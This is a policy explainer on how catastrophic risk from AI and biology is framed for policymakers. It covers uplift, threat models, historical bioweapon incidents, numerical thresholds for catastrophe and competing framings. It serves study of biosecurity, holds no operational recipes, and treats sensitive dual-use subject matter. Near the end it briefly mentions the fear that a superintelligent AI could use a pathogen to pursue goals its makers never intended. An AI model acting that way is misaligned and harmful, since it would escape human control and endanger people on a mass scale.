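# How the global catastrophic risk from AI and biology is framed for policymakers

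## What is the risk that policymakers are being warned about?

AIxBio is policy shorthand for the intersection of artificial intelligence (AI) and the life sciences. Since 2023, analysts have warned governments that AI could help someone cause a pandemic, by accident or on purpose. They class this as a global catastrophic risk, the risk of an event that seriously damages human well-being worldwide. When the cause is a biological agent, such as a virus or bacterium, the narrower term is global catastrophic biological risk, which includes both natural and man-made outbreaks. Analysts disagree about how many deaths an event must cause to qualify.

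The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* is a typical version of the warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, developed it with the AIxBio Global Forum, a group of international experts. The signatories, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the geneticist George Church, expect AI to speed up vaccines, treatments and the detection of outbreaks. They also expect it to raise the risk of a harmful release, deliberate or accidental, that could do as much damage as COVID-19 "or potentially much worse". Much of this concerns the future, and *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes many of the most serious routes to harm as still speculative. That report came out of discussions among more than 50 experts whom the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy group, brought together in June 2025.

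### Two kinds of AI system

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, are general-purpose AI systems trained mainly on text. Biological design tools are AI systems trained on biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. Sandbrink (2023) coined the name "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* and argued that the two kinds of system pose different risks. Later briefings have largely kept the distinction.

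A language model can assist with ordinary research by pulling together the literature, helping to plan an experiment, writing the code that analyses the results and suggesting why something went wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes one such system, CRISPR-GPT, which junior researchers used to plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. The same help could serve someone who meant harm. Much of the relevant information is already on the internet, but Sandbrink pointed out that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can combine many sources, pitch the answer at a beginner's level and bring up a problem that the user did not know to ask about.

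Design tools predict the structures of biological molecules or propose new ones. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which researchers use in the search for drugs and vaccines. Other tools propose molecules that do not exist in nature. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used the Evo models to generate complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. This type of virus does not infect people. Chan and colleagues also stress that predicting a structure, designing a working protein, building a viable virus and producing one that is dangerous to humans are separate achievements. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Sandbrink worries that better tools might eventually let a skilled team design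 something worse than nature has produced. Analysts often summarize these risks by saying that language models lower the barrier to misuse and design tools raise the ceiling on harm.

In practice, the two kinds of system are merging. Developers are adding chat interfaces to design software, and general-purpose AI agents can now run specialised tools on a user's behalf. It is unclear how much this helps beginners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, finds little research on the question. The two kinds of system also differ in how much control developers have over their use. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account, but most biological AI tools are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot take them back. Chan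 and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 biological AI tools across 76 countries.

### Uplift, tacit knowledge and threat models

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with the tools already available. Suppose twenty beginners each try to grow a harmless bacterium in a laboratory, ten using the internet and ten using the internet and a chatbot. If five of the first ten succeed and six of the others do, the success rate rises from 50% to 60%, an uplift of ten percentage points. With so few people, the difference could easily be luck, so a real study would need more of them. Even a chatbot that gives flawless instructions provides no uplift if the beginners could have found equally good ones online. Researchers often use harmless tasks like this one as stand-ins for weapons work, because a realistic test could break national law or international treaties.

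The beginners who failed may have had good instructions, but they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from mentors, and that written instructions do not fully convey. The usual example is handling a pipette, the instrument that measures out small volumes of liquid. Sandbrink thought AI assistants would do little to provide this kind of muscle memory, but might supply two other kinds of tacit knowledge: undocumented tweaks to a procedure that someone could put into words, and the "communal" knowledge that comes from combining many specialisms.

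Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University who studies past weapons programmes, thinks this overstates what AI can do. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that a beginner cannot tell a good instruction from a bad one, and that even a correct procedure needs adjusting to the local water, equipment and reagents. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "communal knowledge", which she uses for knowledge that a team creates by working together, that no single member holds, and that tends to vanish when the team splits up. An AI system with a broad scientific education could plausibly stand in for a missing specialist, but it is much harder to see how it could replace a team's years of shared practice.

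Whether a given amount of uplift matters depends on who receives it, so analysts use threat models, which are explicit descriptions of who might cause harm, with what means and by what route. "A trained laboratory employee with a grievance uses a chatbot to get past a technical problem" is a threat model, though it lacks detail. Analysts can check each part of it and ask which safeguard would apply, which they can't do with a claim as vague as "AI makes bioterrorism easier."

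### Accidents, individuals, groups and states

The broadest division is between accidental and deliberate harm. Chan and colleagues use "biosafety" to mean preventing accidental exposure or release in legitimate research, and "biosecurity" to mean preventing deliberate or unauthorised acts. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) that policymakers have tended to neglect accidents. CNAS says AI could contribute to them through automated laboratories, which may fail in the ways other complex automated systems have, and through commercial and national competition that rewards speed over caution.

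On the deliberate side, AI would help different people in different ways:

- An individual acting alone mainly gains information and troubleshooting, and still has to do the physical work.
- An organised group can pool skills and equipment, so it is better placed to turn information into action.
- An insider already has access to a laboratory, and can get around the checks that would stop a stranger. A chatbot's refusals matter less here.
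- A state starts with experts and facilities. Its relative gain is probably small, but Chan and colleagues note that a modest improvement to a large programme could matter more in absolute terms.

States have had reasons not to use biological weapons, which are imprecise and may harm the side that uses them. The United States developed some in the 1960s but, according to Sandbrink, never put them in its war plans, because they did not keep well and might have infected friendly troops. CNAS considers large-scale attacks by states unlikely in the near term for much the same reason. It notes that AI could change this by making the weapons precise, though that remains speculative.

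### From the 1972 treaty to COVID-19

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war, but several countries reserved the right to retaliate with them. According to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, these reservations reduced the protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, also bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* page lists 189 member states. The treaty has no inspection system to verify that members comply.

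The Soviet Union exploited that omission almost immediately. It signed the treaty and, at about the same time, secretly began expanding its own weapons programme, using new genetic engineering techniques to seek strains better suited to war than natural ones. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates this second phase from around 1972. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the authorities blamed on tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the treaty, but Russian officials have since gone back to denying it. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from scientists who defected or later told their stories.

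Attacks by private groups look very different. In 1984, followers of the Indian mystic Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, hoping to keep voters at home and win a county election. At least 751 people fell ill (Torok, Tauxe and colleagues, 1997, *Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*). It took more than a year to link the group to the outbreak, and the decisive evidence came from criminal investigators rather than health officials. In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The FBI came to suspect a vaccine researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 without standing trial. If the FBI was right, an insider with expert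 training carried out the best-known bioterrorist attack of recent decades.

Ten years later, the argument moved to legitimate science. In 2011 it emerged that teams in Wisconsin and Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread more easily among mammals, to learn whether it could cause a pandemic. Critics feared that there would be an accident or that someone would copy the work. The opinion article *Lab leaks happen, and not just in China* recalls that the dispute led to a three-year moratorium on funding for such experiments. The dispute also made "dual-use" research, which can be used for good or harm, a lasting concern of governments.

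COVID-19 then showed how deadly a pandemic can be. The Federation of American Scientists puts the toll at 9 million deaths or more. CNAS uses an estimate of nearly 29 million from *The Economist*, which counted deaths above the number normally expected. Most scientists think the virus reached people from animals, though some still argue for a laboratory accident. The origin matters less for biosecurity policy than one might expect, because the pandemic exposed defences that would be just as weak against a deliberate release.

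### Why attacks by small groups have been rare

Attempted biological attacks are uncommon by all three of the following counts, which differ partly because they cover different things. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 article, draws on a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year, of which only the anthrax letters killed anyone. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a 2025 review, gives 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 through 2019. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* weapons by non-state groups lists 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 through 2020.

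Part of the explanation is that very few people want to start an epidemic, and the rest is that it is difficult to do. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult, had money and a lead scientist with a doctorate in virology, and its biological weapons still failed. The scientist had the relevant published procedures but could not make them work. Sandbrink thinks that an AI assistant might have helped him. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) would look instead at the organisation around him, having found in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that management, teamwork and social environment decided whether programmes succeeded, and that secrecy made all of these worse by stopping people from sharing what they knew.

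Her best evidence comes from the Soviet Union. When a Russian institute sent its anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan for production, the factory still needed five years, despite receiving samples and extensive instructions. The original designers had to come and work alongside the staff, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years. If a superpower struggled to copy its own work, an amateur group with a chatbot is unlikely to succeed. But producing a weapon at industrial scale differs from carrying out a terrorist attack, and the public record may be incomplete. Jeff Alstott, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a Senate hearing in September 2023 that classified files contained "fairly recent close-ish calls" with non-state groups.

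### How AI entered the debate

The first widely noticed demonstration concerned chemistry. In 2022 researchers took an AI model built for drug discovery, set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and obtained designs for plausible new toxic chemicals. ChatGPT appeared that November, and in 2023 a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave students without scientific training an hour with chatbots, which named potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise circulated widely, but as Sandbrink noted at the time, it had no comparison group with internet access alone, so it could not measure how much the chatbots helped beyond what students could have found online.

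Politicians took up the subject within months. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate hearing of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. In September Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, spoke of a "small window" for action. In November Kamala Harris, then US vice president, said that AI-made biological weapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". In 2024 CNAS looked back at these statements and judged that AI's effect on biological risk had so far been marginal. By 2025 several developers were releasing models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

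Governments now hear about the risk from many sources. The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest expert assessment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, issued a consensus in April 2026 that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. In Washington, NTI, CNAS, the Federation of American Scientists and the research organisation RAND all publish on the subject, as does the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience does similar work in London. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind assess their own models.

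These sources are less independent than the list suggests. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, paid for the Federation of American Scientists' report, and a member of its staff wrote one of the background papers. Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, signed the NTI statement, as did an employee of Anthropic. A policymaker who receives five similar briefings may be hearing from the same few dozen people. This doesn't make the warning wrong, and some overlap is hard to avoid because few people know both AI and biology well.

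## When does a biological event count as a global catastrophe?

Academics who study global catastrophic risk have deliberately left its lower limit vague. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, exclude a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, but include one that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion, even if some region escapes it. They saw no need to set an exact threshold between those figures, which differ by a factor of a thousand. Some readers have set one anyway, including Baum (2009), whose review of the book gave its definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage.

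Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as the worst subset of global catastrophic risks: those that threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss in the quality of life. Briefings on AI and biology sometimes shift from one category to the other. Kamala Harris's remark about "the very existence of humanity" described an existential risk, but a repeat of COVID-19, the comparison in the NTI statement, would fall far short of one.

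In *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security defined a global catastrophic biological risk as an event that could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector could not contain together. The definition sets no minimum death toll, and whether an outbreak meets it depends as much on defences as on the pathogen. Four Stanford researchers made this point in an accompanying commentary, arguing that weak public health systems could turn an otherwise manageable outbreak into a catastrophe. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch noted that the definition can be hard to apply in practice, because an event that goes on to kill 100 million people may not look like a global catastrophe at the start.

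Congress wrote its own definition into law in December 2022. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It limits "existential risk" to human extinction, a narrower usage than Bostrom and Cirkovic's. Its definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" is looser, because the systemic failure of critical infrastructure is enough to qualify and the damage need not be global. The Act's examples of these threats include severe pandemics and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies.

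The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of these risks. The first report was due within a year, and later ones are due every ten years. RAND (2024) produced the first assessment, which looks 30 years ahead. Ten years is a long interval for a subject that includes AI, given that ChatGPT was released about three weeks before the Act became law.

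Whether COVID-19 counts as a global catastrophe depends on which document a policymaker reads. *For the Good of the Globe* cites the World Health Organization's estimate of around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is enough to meet Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition. The Johns Hopkins test is harder to apply, since governments failed to contain the virus but eventually reduced its harm with vaccines. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) use a stricter definition in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, reserving the term for events that could severely damage human civilisation and might jeopardise its long-term survival. They call COVID-19 a "warning shot".

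### Thresholds with numbers

People who run surveys or write laws usually need a number, and the ones in circulation run from 50 deaths to 100 million.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets one of the lowest thresholds for a catastrophe. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law lists expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon as one way this could happen. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, the threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

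The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions, has used two very different thresholds. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from mid-2026, asked about any AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of language models and biological weapons, asked about a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths.

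In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) counts an outbreak as an "epidemic" if a transmissible pathogen causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, uses "severe harm" for anything that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti uses a single figure of $100 billion.

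*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts by the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, sets a higher bar. Its top level of harm begins at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. According to MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, harms that can't be counted in deaths or dollars also qualify, such as a collapse of democratic norms. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* has the highest bar, with global catastrophe at about 100 million deaths. This is the fifth of its six categories, after "incidents", "events", "disasters" and "crises" and before extinction.

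The table compares three real events with these thresholds by size alone, regardless of cause. The 2009 influenza pandemic is the hardest to place because its death toll is uncertain. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated the true toll at roughly 150,000 to 575,000.

| Source and term | Threshold | Anthrax letters, 2001 (5 deaths) | Influenza, 2009 | COVID-19 |
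|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Not on casualties | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 survey | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion | Not on deaths | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Yes | Yes |
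| Righetti, "epidemic" | Over 10,000 excess deaths, transmissible pathogen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, epidemic study | Over 100,000 deaths | No | On estimated deaths, but not on confirmed ones | Yes |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, top level | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion | No | Not on deaths | Yes |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, "global catastrophe" | 10,000 deaths too few, 10 million enough | No | In the vague range | Yes, on estimates of excess deaths |
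| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, "global catastrophic risk" | About 100 million deaths | No | No | No |

Several of the thresholds pair a death toll with a sum of money, and the pairs are hard to reconcile. The MIT and Queensland survey pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. Righetti treats the same sum as equivalent to about 12,000 deaths, or more than $8 million per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey pairs it with 50 deaths. For a large outbreak, the monetary threshold will often be easier to meet. An epidemic that killed 20,000 people, far fewer than a million, could disrupt trade and travel enough to meet the MIT and Queensland threshold on cost.

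Some figures describe a single event and others an average. Righetti compares OpenAI's threshold with an expected annual loss, which is the chance of an epidemic in a given year multiplied by its likely toll. An expected loss of 12,000 deaths a year could come from a 1% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 1.2 million people. In most years nobody would die. By Righetti's valuation, the annual average would just reach $100 billion, while the epidemic itself would come to about a hundred times that. A reader who took 12,000 as the toll of the epidemic in this example would underestimate it a hundredfold.

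### How the choice changes the answer

A threshold of 50 deaths covers many threat models, such as a disgruntled laboratory worker, a small group with a toxin, or an accident at a single site. The Oregon salad-bar poisonings killed nobody, so they would have met California's threshold only if enough of the illnesses were "serious". Righetti's definition excludes anthrax, however many people it kills, because anthrax does not spread from person to person the way influenza does. A threshold of 100 million deaths covers only a pandemic several times deadlier than COVID-19. Few people who might want to cause harm could plausibly produce one, so the analysis shifts towards states and highly skilled teams.

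The threshold also changes how probable the event looks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a pattern from earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism, in which the likelihood of an attack killing at least a given number of people falls with the square root of that number. Raising the bar from 10,000 deaths to a million therefore makes a qualifying attack ten times less likely, and raising it to 100 million makes it a hundred times less likely. The article fairly calls this extrapolation "naive". Almost every biological attack on record killed nobody or a handful of people, so there is no data on attacks with the highest death tolls. Contagious diseases may not follow the pattern either, because an outbreak can grow far beyond what the attacker planned if it takes hold, but may otherwise end after a few cases.

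Forecasts are also lower for larger events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert thought an event above the 50-death threshold was more likely than not by 2050. In the institute's epidemic study, the median expert put the annual risk at a fraction of 1%. Either figure could appear in a headline as "the risk of an AI catastrophe", but the two questions also cover different periods and causes, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone.

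Changing the death threshold can reverse which group of forecasters seems more worried. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* discusses a tournament that included biorisk experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a track record of accurate forecasts. The experts predicted more biological weapons attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000.

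AI's contribution is harder to estimate because it depends on what people can already do. People have poisoned a few dozen others without AI, so it may add little to the chance that a small attack succeeds, though it could increase the number of attempts. Very few people could make a virus capable of starting an epidemic, so if AI substantially widened that group, it could account for much of the remaining risk. This is roughly why Righetti studied individuals and groups of up to five. They are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to change the outcome. For the most severe events, the limit may be whether a sufficiently dangerous pathogen is possible at all. Help with routine laboratory work matters less at that scale, and the capabilities of biological design tools matter more.

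### Should the largest harms come first?

In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that evaluations, the tests that show what an AI model can do, should begin with capabilities that could help create something transmissible and set off a pandemic in people, or a comparable event in animals, plants or the environment. Checking a model for its ability to contribute to every conceivable biological accident or crime would be a huge task. Pannu and colleagues would evaluate a model before its release, while its developer can still add safeguards or restrict access.

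Their main reason is that transmissible agents can spread beyond the people first exposed. A toxin or a non-contagious bacterium can kill many people, but it harms only those exposed to it. A contagious disease keeps spreading, fills hospitals and forces governments into containment measures that do damage of their own. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024), which makes an earlier version of the argument, adds that there may be little chance to stop such an event once it has begun. It also disregards intent, so a model that made a disastrous accident more likely would matter as much as one that helped a terrorist.

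The second reason is that narrow rules would avoid restricting most biological research, which carries little risk to the public. *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, a short brief for Congress from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes the present risks as low and recommends rules aimed only at pathogens that could cause a "global mass-casualty event". It does not define that phrase. It also criticizes the lack of government guidance on which biological risks from AI matter most for national security. Without such guidance, each developer and researcher picks their own threshold.

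The square-root rule, if it holds, gives this position some quantitative support. Under the rule, attacks that are ten times deadlier are only about three times rarer, so each tenfold increase in severity adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one before, and the rarest attacks account for most of the total. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* points out that conventional terrorism has followed this pattern in the United States, where the attacks of 11 September 2001 account for most of the deaths.

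A priority category limited to pandemic risks would exclude every biological attack by a private group that has hurt people. Neither the salmonella in Oregon nor the anthrax letters threatened to start a pandemic. A developer that tested only for pandemic capabilities could release a model that would help someone repeat the anthrax letters on a larger scale, without detecting the problem. Pannu and colleagues concede that traditional biosafety gives more attention to smaller but more common harms. Righetti, who also concentrates on epidemics, says that anthrax and state programmes need separate analyses.

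Nobody has observed the largest harms, so a policy that puts them first relies most heavily on judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic accept that no rigorous method can assign a probability to a serious biological attack in the next decade, but they think it would be a mistake to study only the risks that are easy to measure, since that would leave out many of the largest. Their argument is a good reason to investigate pandemics, but it doesn't establish how much more money and attention pandemics should get.

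Pannu and colleagues argue for starting with pandemics when deciding which tests to run first on a new model, if time and expertise are short. The case for starting with pandemics is strongest there and weaker for biosecurity as a whole. Health departments must also prepare for smaller incidents such as a contaminated salad bar, and a threshold of a million deaths doesn't help the police and doctors who would respond to them.

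## How do analysts frame the threat?

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had hidden their countries while asking its Claude models for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. The company banned the accounts. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* collected some of the reactions. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur in Paris, had seen no example that would have been impossible without AI, though he thought AI put such work within reach of more people. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the disclosure whether the research had links to a state weapons programme. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, saw no evidence of an imminent attack, but he worried about AI speeding up advanced biology while drug supplies depend on foreign raw materials and people are losing trust in the institutions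 that would respond to an outbreak.

Eloit, Koblentz and Esvelt were looking at the same five cases, but Eloit was thinking mainly about access, Koblentz about states and Esvelt partly about the response. Briefings for policymakers differ in much the same way. Five framings recur, and they differ in who would cause the harm and what the harm would be. They overlap, and analysts often use two or three at once.

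### Lower barriers and a higher ceiling

The most familiar framing distinguishes lower barriers from a higher ceiling. Sandbrink illustrates this with four charts of how much biological harm different people could do. In the first, which represents the present, most people can do almost none and a few can do a lot. In the second, language models raise nearly everyone's ability but leave the maximum about the same. In the third, design tools raise the maximum. The fourth combines both effects, and a significant number of people reach the new maximum. The Federation of American Scientists calls the spread of existing abilities "diffusion" and the growth in what experts can attempt "amplification".

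Diffusion gets most of the public attention. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns policymakers about "evil morons" with genius-level AI to help them. Both are concerned with an attack that kills a great many people, carried out by someone who could not have managed it without AI.

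The best argument for this framing is that few people would start a pandemic, few people could, and, as Transformer notes, the two groups rarely overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would start a pandemic if they could, and that 30,000 people have the skills. The expected number of people with both the intent and the skills is 0.03, so there is probably nobody. If AI raised the number with the skills to 3 million, the expected number would be three, without any change in people's motives. The calculation assumes that murderous intent is as common among trained biologists as among everyone else, which may overstate it among biologists or understate it among the people AI would add.

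AI could also increase the number of attempts without making anyone more capable. Sandbrink notes that al-Qaeda began seriously pursuing anthrax only after American officials had talked publicly about the danger of bioterrorism. A chatbot that makes the task look straightforward might similarly encourage people who underestimate the difficulty of laboratory work. Most of them would fail, but more attempts would make it more likely that one succeeds.

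Making a weapon takes many stages, however, so the image of a single barrier is misleading. According to a University of Cambridge analysis, AI's usefulness depends on the stage, who is doing the work and how much of the advice they can absorb. Dividing people into novices and experts also leaves out those with a little training, such as a former biology student, who may be better able than a complete beginner to use a model's advice. The two kinds of system are also merging. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how this helps experts as well as non-experts, so the same product can contribute to both diffusion and amplification.

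The framing's claim about novices is easier to test than its claim about experts. Diffusion would look much less worrying if beginners with the best available models repeatedly did no better at real laboratory work than beginners with only the internet. A trial published in February 2026 found no significant difference between two such groups. The claim about experts would lose support if design tools stopped improving or kept producing only close relatives of existing organisms.

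### A weapons problem and a contest between states

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to a meeting with officials in the building next to the West Wing of the White House. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) reports that the tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and that Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration was an effective way to present AI as a weapons problem to national security officials, but it was weaker as evidence. It showed that a specialist with a chatbot could work out what to collect, but not that a beginner could have done the same or put the ingredients together.

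Analysts who use this framing also worry about terrorists, but give much more attention to states. The threat might be a covert attack, a secret programme that a rival discovers too late, or an accident in a foreign laboratory. CNAS cites the State Department's concerns about the possible biological weapons capabilities of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. CNAS considers the danger of accidents especially serious in China, where it sees competitive pressure adding to other weaknesses in the biotechnology sector.

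The framing's strongest argument is that AI might remove states' main reason for restraint, the danger that a biological weapon will harm the side that uses it. Nobody has demonstrated the ability to confine a weapon's effects to a chosen population or region, but CNAS argues that a government that could do so could damage an enemy's food supply or cause a health crisis with less fear for its own people.

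*The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, frames the threat as part of US competition with China. It argues that the United States cannot assume its rivals will accept the same ethical limits, and that it must keep its lead in both AI and biotechnology. It therefore treats heavy regulation as a security risk alongside misuse. However, the report opens with a scenario in which one determined person with minimal training creates a plague, famine or surprise biological attack. American technological leadership would do little to stop that person and might provide the tools for the attack.

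Rivalry between states can itself increase the risk. In a paper for the Federation, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute suggests that states may start an arms race if they believe others are using AI to improve biological weapons, or even defences against them. False alarms, including ones AI generates, could add confusion during a crisis. Participants at the Federation's meeting also warned against borrowing a single approach from the control of other weapons of mass destruction. Governments can't account for biological knowledge, or for equipment that thousands of ordinary laboratories use, in the way they can for highly enriched uranium.

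According to CNAS, two lines of research would show whether states' incentives are changing: why some people are genetically more susceptible to a disease, and how to engineer viruses precisely. If both failed, the argument about precise weapons would be much weaker. Evidence about intentions is much harder to obtain. Koblentz said that to judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme, he would look at the scientist's publications, the institution, its funding and other signs that the country has such a programme. An AI company reviewing an account sees very little of this.

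### One more source of pandemics

Jason Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses move between species, proposed a middle path he considers less flashy in War on the Rocks in October 2026. He thinks AI can already help moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but he doesn't think it can invent a virus from nothing or let anyone make one without access to essential parts of the biology supply chain. He therefore sees the near-term danger as similar to that from natural pandemics and older biotechnology, and thinks the best defence is to get better at stopping outbreaks of viruses that scientists already know.

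On this view, it hardly matters whether an outbreak starts with a bat, a careless technician or a terrorist, because doctors would have to detect and treat it in much the same way. The framing has a practical attraction, since money spent on preparedness is useful even if AI turns out to add very little to the threat. Steph Guerra, a RAND researcher, also favours several layers of protection over a single barrier, but *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) puts more stress on acting before AI-enabled weapons become a proven capability.

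Kaelber's case rests partly on the AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria. Only about 5% of the designs worked, and every one that did was at least 92% identical to a known virus. Turning a design into a living virus also took a lot of skilled manual work. But he expects the success rate to rise, as it has for proteins designed to bind to a chosen target. He writes that perhaps one in a thousand of these worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. Small teams are becoming able to do projects that once needed large ones.

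Kaelber says current tools can help people alter a virus so that it evades existing drugs, yet he makes the ability to counter known viruses the cornerstone of defence. A stockpiled drug may be useless against a strain altered to evade it. Disease surveillance and rapid vaccine production would still help, so his argument works better for general systems than for particular medicines. He accepts the need for some measures specific to AI and engineered biology, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

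Treating all outbreaks alike also leaves out the attacker's ability to plan. Unlike a natural virus, an attacker can choose a crowded place or a time when hospitals are full, and can try again after a failure. Preparedness limits the damage, but it doesn't help identify the attacker or discourage the next one. The framing would be much harder to defend if a design tool produced a working virus very unlike anything known, or if automated laboratories no longer needed trained technicians. Kaelber expects such laboratories to become more common in the 2030s.

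### A route to human extinction

Some warnings describe a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19, in two versions that need different evidence. In the first, people use AI to create a pathogen that could end civilisation or kill everyone. Sandbrink considers this possible and points to "omnicidal" groups, such as Aum Shinrikyo, that want to cause as much indiscriminate death as they can. The second, described in Common Dreams' *Scientists Sound Alarm on AI-Generated Biological Viruses Amid Unregulated Industry*, is the fear that a superintelligent AI system, one far more capable than any human, might use a pathogen to achieve goals its makers never intended.

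The main argument is that a designed virus could be more dangerous than a natural one, because evolution does not select viruses for how much harm they do. A virus that kills its host too quickly has less chance to spread, and biologists have suggested that this produces a trade-off between deadliness and contagiousness. Someone designing a virus to be both deadly and contagious would not face that pressure. In an interview that Wiblin published for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange rejects the saying that nature is the worst bioterrorist. He compares biology with materials science, where engineers have made substances much stronger than anything in nature, and says that some AI-designed viruses outperformed the best natural ones of their kind.

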